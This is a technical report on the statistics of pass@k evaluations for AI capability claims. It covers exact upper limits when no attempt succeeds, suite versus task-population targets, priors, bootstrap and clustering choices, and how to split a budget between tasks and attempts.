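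Another claim concerns the average pass@k over the N tasks in the suite. Let x be the probability that k attempts at a given task all fail, so that its pass@k is 1 − x. All n attempts at that task fail with probability x^(n/k). The probability that every attempt in the suite fails is the product of these terms over the N tasks. For a given average, a product of N numbers is largest when the numbers are equal. So if the suite's average pass@k is A, the probability of a record without successes is at most (1 − A)^(nN/k). Setting this to 0.05 gives

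average pass@k on the suite ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(nN))

The limit depends only on the total number of attempts, nN, so 20 tasks with 100 attempts each give the same limit as 200 tasks with 10 attempts each.

The third claim is about the population of tasks from which the suite is a random sample. Let A now be the average pass@k over that population. If the evaluator draws a task at random, k attempts at it all fail with probability 1 − A. She makes n attempts, which is at least k, and all n can fail only if the first k do. The task therefore yields no success with probability at most 1 − A, and N independently drawn tasks all yield none with probability at most (1 − A)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives

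average pass@k in the population ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The number of attempts has dropped out. With N = 20, n = 100 and k = 10, the limits are:

| Claim | 95% upper limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@10 on one task | 1 − 0.05^(k/n) | 25.9% |
| Average pass@10 on the 20 tasks tested | 1 − 0.05^(k/(nN)) | 1.5% |
| Average pass@10 in the task population | 1 − 0.05^(1/N) | 13.9% |

All three come from the same 2,000 failures, so an evaluator who reports one of them has to name its target.

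The 25.9% limit also holds for whichever of the 20 tasks the system is most likely to solve. If that task had a pass@10 above 25.9%, the chance of all 100 of its attempts failing would be below 5%, and the chance of no successes across the whole suite would be no higher. So the evaluator doesn't have to widen the limit to account for testing 20 tasks. But a suite average of at most 1.5% still allows one task to have a pass@10 of 25.9%, since the average would be 1.3% if the system could never solve the other 19.

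### Why more attempts don't lower the population limit

If a system always solves 13.9% of the tasks in a population and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 13.9% for every k. A suite of 20 tasks drawn at random from that population has a 0.861^20, or 5%, chance of containing none that the system can solve. Every attempt on such a suite would fail, even if the evaluator ran a million attempts per task.

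This population is why the limit can't be lower. Suppose another method gave a limit of 10% after 20 tasks without a success. If the system always solved 12% of the tasks in the population and never solved the rest, the method would give this false limit 0.88^20, or 7.8%, of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% coverage allows. A lower limit requires an extra assumption about how success probabilities vary between tasks.

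Real tasks may not split so neatly into certain successes and impossibilities. If every task in the population had the same p, the population average would equal the suite average and the 1.5% limit would cover both. But a record of zeros gives no evidence about how much tasks differ, so an evaluator who assumes they are alike needs other evidence for that assumption.

A small suite drawn from an ordinary benchmark can produce no successes even when the model's average pass@1000 on the full benchmark is well above zero. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, used public records of 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct at each of 140 competition programming problems. The model never solved 87 of them, yet its average pass@1000 over all 140 was about 29%. If an evaluator had picked four of the 140 problems at random, the probability that all four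 came from those 87 would have been 14.5% (own calculation). In that case, she would have found no successes even after using all 40,000 recorded attempts.

The next table gives the limits for suites of different sizes when every attempt fails (own calculation). The suite limits assume n = 100 and k = 10. The population limits hold for any n ≥ k.

| Tasks N | Limit for the suite average | Limit for the population average |
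|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 13.9% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| 59 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

It takes 59 tasks to support a claim that the population average is at most 5%, and 299 to support a claim that it is at most 1%. Both numbers roughly follow the rule of three, applied to tasks instead of attempts, so 3/N approximates the upper bound well for all but the smallest suites.

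More attempts therefore can't replace more tasks when a claim extends beyond the suite. With 2,000 attempts and k = 10, the population limit is 13.9% if the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and 1.5% if she makes ten at each of 200. The limit for the suite average is 1.5% in both cases, but the limit for a single task rises from 25.9% to 95% with the wider suite. The wider suite may also be too expensive, since writing and checking 180 more tasks can cost far more than running the model.

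Treating 2,000 attempts as independent draws from the population would wrongly give an upper limit of 0.15% for pass@1, about 90 times lower than the valid 13.9% (own calculation). The distortion is smaller when some attempts succeed. In the 20-task simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, ignoring the grouping by task shrinks the standard error from 0.073 to 0.025.

Like any claim about the population, the 13.9% also assumes that the evaluator drew her tasks from it at random.

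### When the attacker makes more attempts than the evaluator

So far k has been at most n, but an attacker may make 1,000 attempts at a task where the evaluator made 100. Singh and Singh give an interval for the population that is valid for every k ≥ n, whatever the distribution of success probabilities.

The interval uses one number from the record, the count of tasks with no success in n attempts. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn task yields no success. A Clopper-Pearson interval for q, from a to b, follows from that count and N. The interval for the probability that k attempts at a random task all fail is then

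a^(k/n) ≤ probability that all k fail ≤ b

and pass@k lies between 1 − b and 1 − a^(k/n).

For the proof, let X = (1 − p)^n be the probability that n attempts at a task all fail. X varies from task to task, and its average over the population is q. The probability that k attempts at the task all fail is X^(k/n). Since X is between 0 and 1 and k/n is at least 1, X^(k/n) is never larger than X, so its average is at most q, which is at most b. For the lower bound, x^(k/n) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of X^(k/n) is at least q^(k/n), which is at least a^(k/n). Both bounds hold whenever q lies between a and b, so the new interval has at least the coverage of the old one.

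Singh and Singh use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% for errors in each direction. An inability claim can spend the whole 5% on the upper limit for pass@k. When all N tasks yield no success, a is then 0.05^(1/N), and the limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(k/(nN)). This is the formula for the average over the fixed suite, so the two targets share a limit once k reaches n. For 20 tasks with 100 failed attempts each (own calculation):

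| Attacker's attempts k | Limit for the suite average | Limit for the population average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 500 | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 2,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Zero successes in 2,000 attempts is thus compatible with a system that solves three quarters of tasks for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at each. In the population that produces this limit, unlike the earlier one, every task has the same p of about 0.0015. That is too small to reliably produce a success in 2,000 attempts, but large enough that 1,000 attempts at one task succeed most of the time.

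Raising n to 1,000 lowers the population limit at k = 1,000 from 77.6% to 13.9%. Once n reaches k, the number of attempts the attacker can make, only adding tasks lowers the limit further.

The interval also works when a few tasks yield successes. If the system solves one of the 20 tasks at least once in 100 attempts, the one-sided limit on the population's pass@100 rises from 13.9% to 21.6% (own calculation).

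Singh and Singh checked the widths by simulation, using the observed success rates on four sets of benchmark problems as the true probabilities. They simulated 20,000 evaluations for each set, with 16 attempts per task and between 127 and 140 tasks, and computed the interval for k = 1,000. Converted from failure rates to pass@k, the results are:

| Problems and model | True pass@1000 | Median 95% interval |
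|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 58.3% to 100% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 72.5% to 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 95.7% to 100% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 10.1% to 100% |

The interval contained the true value in all 20,000 simulations of each set, so it is wider than it needs to be. On CodeContests the true pass@1000 is 29%, but the upper limit is within one part in ten million of 100%, which makes it useless. The limit is this high because it equals 1 − 0.77^62.5, where 0.77 is the approximate lower limit on the share of tasks without a success and 62.5 is k/n.

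Singh and Singh call the interval deliberately coarse because it ignores whether a task had one success or 15. They outline a sharper version that would use all the counts but don't build it. They also prove that, for k above n, some uncertainty generally remains however many tasks the evaluator adds. But when every attempt fails, the coarse interval discards no information, because every count is zero. Its upper limit is then the lowest that any method with 95% coverage can give without further assumptions.

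### What a prior changes

To say that p has a 95% chance of being below some value, the evaluator needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the record to give a posterior distribution, and the Bayesian 95% upper limit is the value that p falls below with posterior probability 95%. A Clopper-Pearson limit doesn't use a prior, so a limit of 3% doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3%.

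A uniform prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n failures, the posterior probability that p exceeds u is (1 − u)^(n+1), so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This is the Clopper-Pearson limit with one extra failure. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 1. In the notation of the beta family, the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). The posterior after n failures is Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) under the Jeffreys prior, which has no simple formula for the limit but is easy to compute. For one task (own calculation):

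| Method | Limit on p, n = 10 | Limit on pass@10, n = 10 | Limit on p, n = 100 | Limit on pass@10, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 25.9% | 95% | 2.95% | 25.9% |
| Uniform prior | 23.8% | 93% | 2.92% | 25.7% |
| Jeffreys prior | 17.1% | 85% | 1.90% | 17.4% |

The uniform prior changes little, while the Jeffreys prior cuts the limit on p by about a third at both sample sizes. The effect doesn't fade as failures accumulate, because only a success would distinguish a small p from a tiny one, and there are none. The same arithmetic applies to the population with N in place of n. For 20 tasks, the limit on pass@n is 13.3% under a uniform prior and about 9% under a Jeffreys prior.

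Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no default prior is neutral when an event has never occurred. They tried symmetric beta priors, from the uniform prior through the Jeffreys prior to priors with nearly all their weight at 0 and 1. After ten trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's probability, p, ranged from 23.8% down to arbitrarily close to zero. They also note that every symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that p is above a half, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event.

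They suggest using real prior knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But about 0.15% of patients had reacted to the old agent, and the example assumes that doctors were 95% sure the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. With a prior fitted to those beliefs, the limit is 0.11%. Most of that sixteenfold reduction comes from the prior, so the lower limit is only as reliable as the belief that the new agent resembles the old one.

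For a new AI model, the counterpart of the old agent would be an earlier model. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on simulated models with known success rates. A few attempts from the older version helped to rank the new versions, but using 16 of its attempts as the prior made the ranking worse once the new versions had enough attempts of their own. This error is a greater risk for a claim of inability, because the question is whether the new model can do what the old one couldn't. Suppose the old model failed 100 times and the new one has failed ten times. Under a uniform prior, counting all 110 failures lowers the upper limit on p from 23.8% to 2.7% (own calculation), but nearly all of that reduction comes from a model that the evaluator isn't testing.

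A prior can even be the main reason for concluding that a system cannot succeed. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance to p being exactly zero and spreads the other 50% uniformly between 0 and 1. After n failures, the probability that p is zero is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 95% at n = 18. Her 95% upper limit on pass@k is then zero for every k. But a system with p = 0.005, which would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, has a 91% chance of failing 18 times in a row (own calculation).

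Priors can also raise the estimate. Hariri and colleagues recommend a separate uniform prior for each question on a fixed test, partly because bell-curve intervals can shrink to zero width on small samples. In effect, this adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each task. The addition doesn't matter when ranking models, which is their purpose, because it is the same for every model. But for 20 tasks with 100 failures each and no successes, it adds 20 successes. The posterior average of pass@10 across the suite is then 9.0%, six times the exact upper limit of 1.5% (own calculation). The estimate is this high because the prior treats the tasks as unrelated and gives each an even chance of success on the first attempt, which makes a suite that the system can't solve at all very improbable from the start.

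Winkler and colleagues also object that a cautious upper limit can stop being cautious when it is used in another calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate, and with that figure her chance of having the disease was 1.8%. With the posterior average it was 5.3%, so the "conservative" limit had made the disease look less likely.

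Evaluators who treat an old model's upper limit as its actual ability will understate how much a new model has improved. A conservative limit is appropriate, however, for claiming that a model lacks an ability, and the exact limit is the better default there because it needs no prior. An evaluator who wants a lower figure can report it next to the exact limit and state the prior, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance came from the attempts.

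## Theory for a whole suite: resampling attempts and resampling tasks

When a system solves some of the tasks in a suite, the evaluator can report an average pass@k with a standard error or an interval. If she computes the interval by resampling, what she resamples determines whether it applies to the fixed suite or to the task population, whether or not she intends that choice.

### The variance of a suite average

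The suite estimate is the average of N combinatorial estimates, one per task. Each has an attempt variance, which the exact one-task formula gives from p, n and k. Attempts at different tasks are independent, so the variances add, and dividing the sum of the estimates by N divides the variance of the sum by N². For the fixed suite, this gives

attempt-only variance = (average attempt variance within tasks) / N

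For the population target, the evaluator imagines drawing new tasks as well. The law of total variance handles a quantity that depends on two random steps, here choosing the tasks and then running the attempts. The total variance is the average of the variance that the attempts cause once the tasks are fixed, plus the variance of the expected result from one set of tasks to another. The expected result for a given set of tasks is their true average pass@k, because the combinatorial estimator is unbiased. An average of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of one draw, so

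total variance = (variance of true pass@k between tasks + average attempt variance within tasks) / N

Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for success rates and apply the same law to pass@k. Increasing the number of attempts n shrinks only the within-task term, which approaches zero, so reducing the between-task term requires more tasks (a larger N).

Suppose that tasks in a population are equally likely to have p = 0 or p = 0.1, and that k = 5. The true pass@5 of a task is then either 0 or 0.410, with an average of 0.205 and a between-task variance of 0.0419. With ten attempts, the attempt variance is 0.1068 for a solvable task and zero for an impossible one, so the average is 0.0534. For 20 tasks, the standard errors are (own calculation):

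| Attempts per task | Attempt-only standard error | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.046 |

Ten times as many attempts cut the attempt-only error by 70% but the full error by only 30%. If the evaluator divided the same 2,000 attempts among 200 tasks, with ten attempts each, the full standard error would be 0.022.

The balance also depends on k. With 100 attempts at each of the 20 tasks, the full standard error is 0.012 at k = 1 and 0.111 at k = 50, although the attempt-only part at k = 50 is 0.003 (own calculation). In 50 attempts the system almost always solves a task with p = 0.1 and never solves one with p = 0. The average pass@50 across the suite therefore depends almost entirely on how many solvable tasks the evaluator drew. An evaluator who worries about attackers with many attempts may need more tasks than one who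 only wants a single-attempt success rate.

### The case for treating tasks as a sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues for the population target. It assumes that an evaluation's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population", so the score measures an underlying skill instead of performance on one list of questions.

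Under this assumption, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores (for pass@k, the combinatorial estimates) divided by the square root of N. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the between-task and within-task terms separately, because the observed scores already vary for both reasons. Miller uses a normal approximation to turn this standard error into an interval, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or estimator is complicated. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such approximations work for thousands of examples but not for small, specialised benchmarks, which include most dangerous-capability suites.

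Miller also shows how quickly the benefit of repeated attempts shrinks. In his example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the average variance of a single attempt within a task is 1/6. Making two attempts per task instead of one reduces the total variance by a third. Four attempts reduce it by half and six by five ninths, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

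Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero as a lower-compute way to remove attempt noise. In a true/false version of the same example, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every p above a half becomes 1 and every p below a half becomes 0. The attempt noise disappears, but the between-task variance triples to 1/4. For pass@k, the change would also remove the variation between attempts that pass@k is meant to measure.

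### Related tasks

Independent draws are a strong assumption, because many evaluations contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. To compute them, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from every task score, adds up the differences within each group and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares divided by N².

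Suppose four tasks form two families, and the scores are 1 and 1 in one family and 0 and 0 in the other. The differences from the average are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the tasks are treated as unrelated, the variance is the sum of the squared differences divided by N², which is (4 × 0.25)/16, and the standard error is 0.25. The clustered variance instead adds the differences within each family before squaring. These sums are 1 and −1, so the variance is 2/16 and the standard error is 0.35 (own calculation). If each family had scored 1 and 0, the differences would have cancelled within families, and the clustered standard error would have been smaller than the ordinary one.

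Using real results from Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each of 250 school mathematics problems into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator can't infer the size of the correction from the fact that a suite has groups, so she has to compute it.

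In its summary of the paper, Anthropic advises evaluators to cluster on "the unit of randomization", meaning whatever they drew at random. For dangerous-capability tasks, this is often a family of related tasks. If a suite has 20 tasks in five families of four, and the tasks in each family always succeed or fail together, the suite contains only five independent results. Its full standard error is then twice what it would be if all 20 tasks were independent.

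Families also weaken the population limit for a suite without successes, because the limit then depends on the number of families instead of the number of tasks. Five equally large families without a success give a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, compared with 13.9% for 20 independent tasks (own calculation). The 45% limit holds however closely the tasks within a family are related.

The attempt-only variance needs no such correction, because it treats the tasks and their success probabilities as fixed. Under that condition, attempts at related tasks are as independent as attempts at unrelated tasks.

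### When the suite is the target

Differences between tasks aren't a source of error if the evaluator cares only about those tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and of specific open problems in mathematics. An evaluator who asks whether a system can settle a famous conjecture doesn't need an interval that allows for other conjectures.

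An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may want to know whether a model can exploit six known weaknesses in a particular company's network, or whether a new safeguard lowered the success rate on the same 20 tasks as last month. Both questions concern only those specific tasks, so the attempt-only variance is the right one.

Wang thinks most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so the noise from sampling questions must count. But this assumes the questions were sampled at random, and often they weren't. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They describe their suite as a census of one period instead of a random draw, and report results for both targets. In a guide to the bootstrap, engineers at the job-search company Indeed suggest that for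 hand-picked test sets, the interval from resampling tasks should be interpreted as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the particular items included, not as a statement about a wider population.

Reporting both standard errors seems the best practice, since the data are the same and the second calculation is cheap.

### Resampling attempts

An attempt bootstrap simulates rerunning the same suite:

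1. For each task, draw n attempts with replacement from its n recorded attempts.
2. Compute the combinatorial estimate from the drawn attempts and average it over the N tasks.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

Developers use this procedure. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes an Anthropic chart label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and criticizes it for leaving unclear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.

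The target is the fixed suite, but when k is at least 2 the resampled averages are centred on the wrong value. Each attempt drawn in step 1 succeeds with probability c/n, the observed rate, rather than p. The combinatorial estimator is unbiased for whatever success probability generates its data, so its average over the resamples is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This is the plug-in estimate, which is biased downward. With one success in ten attempts, the evaluator reports a pass@5 of 0.50, but her resamples average 0.41. With one success in five attempts, she reports 1 and her resamples average 0.67.

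In the example with 20 tasks and ten attempts each, the resampled averages centre about 0.030 below the reported estimate, and the true standard error is 0.052. The shift matters more with 200 tasks, where it is still 0.030 but the standard error is only 0.016, so the interval sits almost two standard errors too low. With 100 attempts per task, the shift falls to 0.003 (own calculation).

Resampling attempts also understates the spread. Zhou and colleagues note that, at k = 1, resampling from the observed rate shrinks the interval by a factor of about the square root of (n − 1)/n, which makes it 11% too narrow with five attempts and 5% with ten. At k = 5 the shortfall is larger. A solvable task with no successes in ten attempts adds nothing to the resampled spread, and this happens to a solvable task in the example 35% of the time. The attempt bootstrap then gives a standard error of about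 0.039 instead of 0.052 (own calculation).

Both faults make the system look less capable than it is, or the estimate look more certain than it is. An evaluator can avoid them by not resampling. Instead, she can take the unbiased variance estimate from the theory for one task, average it over the tasks, and divide by N. This gives an unbiased estimate of the attempt-only variance, but it needs at least 2k attempts per task. She can then use that variance to put an interval around the combinatorial estimate.

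### Resampling tasks

A task bootstrap simulates drawing a new suite from the population. The evaluator computes the combinatorial estimate for each task once, using all its attempts. She then draws N tasks with replacement from the N tested and averages their estimates, counting a task each time it is drawn. She repeats the draw and the averaging a few thousand times and takes the percentiles as before.

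An interval built by resampling the per-task estimates covers both sources of chance, even without resampling attempts. The estimates vary partly because the tasks differ and partly because of luck in the attempts, and the resamples carry over both kinds of variation. The resamples are also centred correctly, because their expected average is the average of the original estimates. At k = 1 the procedure works even with a single attempt per task.

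Resampling tasks gives an interval that is too wide for the fixed suite. In the example with 100 attempts per task, the resulting error is three times the attempt-only error. For the population target, the interval is slightly too narrow, by a factor of the square root of (N − 1)/N. This is under 3% with 20 tasks but 13% with four (own calculation). Four tasks also allow only 35 different resamples, ignoring order, so the percentiles can take only a few values. If the tasks come in families, the evaluator has to resample whole families, or she will repeat the mistake that clustered standard errors correct.

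One variant draws tasks in the same way but keeps only one randomly chosen attempt from each. When Indeed's engineers simulated this with 200 inputs and five attempts per input, the intervals were more than twice as wide as those from the ordinary task bootstrap. These intervals reflect the error of a single-attempt evaluation, but the reported score is more precise because it averages five attempts per input.

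### Resampling tasks and then attempts

In a two-stage bootstrap, the evaluator draws N tasks, then draws n attempts with replacement within each drawn task and recomputes that task's estimate. This can seem more thorough than a task bootstrap, which resamples only tasks, because it imitates how the data arose, with tasks first and attempts second.

But the observed task scores already contain the luck of the original attempts, and the second stage adds it again. At k = 1, the variance that the procedure reports is approximately

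(between-task variance + (2 − 1/n) × average attempt variance within tasks) / N

With more than a few attempts, the two-stage bootstrap counts attempt noise nearly twice. This widens the interval more when attempt noise makes up more of the total variance. In the simulation by Indeed's engineers, the inputs barely differed in difficulty, so nearly all the variance came from the attempts. By the formula, two-stage intervals should be 31% wider than task-bootstrap intervals (own calculation), and the simulated intervals were 31% wider. In simulations based on the LeetCode results, where problems differed greatly, Zhou and colleagues found that double-counting widened the interval by only 0.3% to 4.8%. They used the two-stage version anyway, because the extra width roughly offset the task bootstrap's tendency to give slightly narrow intervals.

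For k of at least 2, the second stage also shifts the centre of the resamples to the plug-in value. In the example with 20 tasks, ten attempts per task and k = 5, the procedure gives a standard error of about 0.070, close to the true 0.069 (own calculation). They agree only by luck, because plug-in values vary less than combinatorial ones and here this reduction offsets the double-counting. The interval would still be 0.030 too low. The task bootstrap avoids this shift and is simpler.

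### Pooling all attempts

Pooling treats the nN attempts as if each were a separate task. At k = 1, the evaluator computes one overall success rate and applies the usual standard error formula for a proportion with nN observations. The rate is correct if every task has the same number of attempts, but the standard error is not the right one for either resampling attempts or resampling tasks.

The size of the mistake depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in single-attempt outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If S is the total variance of a single outcome, the correct and pooled variances are:

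- fixed suite: (1 − ρ) × S / (nN)
- pooled: S / (nN)
- task population: (1 + (n − 1)ρ) × S / (nN)

Pooling makes the interval too wide for the fixed suite, because it treats stable differences in difficulty as noise, and too narrow for the population of tasks, because it counts repeated attempts at one task as evidence about new tasks. On the LeetCode problems, with five attempts each, the median ρ was 0.74. The pooled interval was too wide for the fixed suite by a median factor of 1.96 and too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05.

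In the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, pooling gave a standard error of 0.025, when the correct one was 0.073. As they increased the attempts per task from 2 to 100, the pooled error kept shrinking, while the correct one levelled off. For their population, theory gives a pooled error of about 0.011 at 100 attempts and a correct error of 0.065 (own calculation), so adding attempts would make the pooled figure more misleading.

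For larger k, pooling all the successes into one rate before computing pass@k also gives the wrong point estimate. An evaluator could instead split each task's attempts into groups of k, score each group by whether it contains a success, and treat the groups as separate tasks. This fixes the estimate but leaves the standard error wrong. The next table compares this grouping method with the bootstraps for the example with 20 tasks and k = 5. Each procedure's entry is the square root of the average variance it would give (own calculation).

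| | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True error, fixed suite | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| True error, task population | 0.069 | 0.048 |
| Attempt bootstrap | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Task bootstrap | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Two-stage bootstrap | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Pooling groups of five attempts | 0.063 | 0.020 |

With ten attempts per task, pooling looks tolerable for the population because each task contributes only two groups. With 100 attempts per task, its error estimate is less than half the true error.

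### Few successes or none

As with a single task, every procedure in the table gives a standard error of zero if no attempt succeeds. An evaluator who draws four tasks from the example population and makes ten attempts at each has a 21% chance of seeing no successes (own calculation), even though the population's average pass@5 is 0.205.

The problem remains when a system solves only one task. Suppose it solves one of 20 tasks on every attempt and fails every attempt at the other 19. The attempt bootstrap gives an average of exactly 5% with no uncertainty, although any of the 19 could have a small positive p. The task bootstrap's resamples do vary, but their 95th percentile is only 15% (own calculation), well below the exact one-sided upper limit of 21.6%. When a suite produces few successes, the evaluator should use the exact limits, which don't rely on the observed spread.

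### Splitting a budget between tasks and attempts

Let t be the cost of writing and checking a new task and a the cost of one attempt. A budget B then buys N = B/(t + na) tasks with n attempts each. Write T for the between-task variance of true pass@k, and V/n for the approximate within-task term, where V is the average of k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k−1) over tasks. Substituting for N gives

total variance ≈ (T + V/n) × (t + na) / B

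Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n. One is T × a × n, which rises with n, and the other is V × t / n, which falls. Their product doesn't depend on n, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

n = √(V × t / (T × a))

Zhou and colleagues derive this rule for k = 1. The extension to larger k is this report's own calculation and requires n to be at least k.

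In the running example V is 0.484 and T is 0.042, so the best n is about 3.4 times the square root of t/a. If a task costs $2,000 and an attempt costs $2, that is roughly 107 attempts. With a budget of $45,000 (own calculation):

| Attempts per task | Tasks affordable | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 0.066 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.048 |
| 300 | 17 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.062 |

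Any number of attempts from 30 to 300 gives an error within 10% of the minimum, so the evaluator doesn't need to find the optimum exactly. This helps because she won't know V and T before she has some data.

If she already has a large bank of tasks, t is zero and the rule sets n to its minimum. Splitting 2,000 attempts across 400 tasks, five per task, gives a standard error of 0.020, compared with 0.022 for 200 tasks with ten attempts each and 0.048 for 20 tasks with 100 attempts each. The exception is when the tasks hardly differ. If every task has p = 0.1, the 20-task design has a slightly smaller standard error than the 400-task design (0.022 against 0.025), because the combinatorial estimator uses attempts more efficiently when more of them are at the same task (own calculation).

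Zhou and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts add little precision. In about 80% of cases, a model solved a LeetCode problem on all five attempts or on none. Compared with one attempt per problem, unlimited attempts could narrow the population interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most. In their view, the main benefit of two or three attempts is that they make it possible to estimate the two variance terms.

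Their figures are for k = 1 at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than usual in work on pass@k, and they warn against applying the figures to other settings. The ceiling can be much higher for larger k. In the running example, going from the minimum of five attempts to unlimited attempts would cut the full standard error from 0.090 to 0.046 (own calculation). Separating the variance terms also takes 2k attempts per task instead of two. The evaluator can then estimate T by subtracting the average of the unbiased within-task variance estimates from the sample variance of the task scores.

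Extra attempts are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, where the evaluator averages the difference in score on each task. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-task variance cancels. This does not happen when the claim is that a single model lacks an ability. Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that attempt noise in these differences is typically larger than task noise. He estimates that on HumanEval, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 8 points to be distinguishable with one attempt per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points when the evaluator averages away the attempt noise. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference that a test would reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

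For the fixed suite, the evaluator can't add tasks, but she can divide the attempts unevenly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies Neyman allocation, a classical rule that makes the number of attempts at each task proportional to the standard deviation of a single attempt's outcome. Since these standard deviations are unknown beforehand, the evaluator first runs a small pilot on every task. The paper's estimator then averages the pilot estimate and the estimate from the new attempts with a weight fixed in advance, which keeps the result unbiased. Dividing all successes by all attempts would introduce bias, because the number of later attempts depends on the pilot results.

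The rule is for k = 1, and using it unchanged for a larger k could allocate attempts to the wrong tasks. At k = 1, the estimate for a task with p = 0.1 is noisier than the estimate for the string-decoding problem with p = 0.005, so the p = 0.1 task should get more attempts. At k = 100, the system is nearly certain to solve the p = 0.1 task, so the estimate for that task has almost no error. The decoding problem has a pass@100 of 0.39 and should get nearly all the attempts (own calculation). But ten pilot attempts on the decoding problem will usually all fail, and an evaluator who estimated the noise from them would stop testing the task with the most uncertain pass@100 estimate.

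*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also splits a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, and uses disagreements between runs on the same task to bound the error. When the repeats agree, its intervals shrink at the fastest worst-case rate that any method can guarantee, including methods that choose each run based on earlier results. Relying on agreement is sensible for an average success rate, because a task with p = 0.005 hardly affects the average, but ten matching failures are weak evidence that an estimate of pass@100 is close to the truth.

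## Simulations and repeated benchmark runs: whether the intervals cover the truth

Most of the usual 95% interval formulas guarantee 95% coverage only for large suites. A researcher can check a formula on a small suite by choosing the true success probabilities, simulating thousands of evaluations and counting how often the interval contains the truth. Bowyer and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and engineers at Indeed have each done this for average success. None measured coverage for pass@k with k of at least 2, though some of their results also apply there.

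### Normal approximations on small suites

Bowyer and colleagues simulated a model that answers each question on a test once, with the same probability of success on every question. They drew 100 values of that probability evenly between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all.

The normal approximation (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gave intervals that were too narrow. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. For the same set-up, the figure is 77% with ten questions and 50% with three (own exact calculation). The main cause is that the model sometimes gets every question wrong or every question right, and the interval then has no width. With three questions, this happens in half of the simulated tests.

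The bootstrap also had coverage well below 95% on small tests. The same faults appear in real results from a LangChain benchmark of 20 questions, in which models spell out words using one software tool per letter. Some normal intervals shrank to a single point, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

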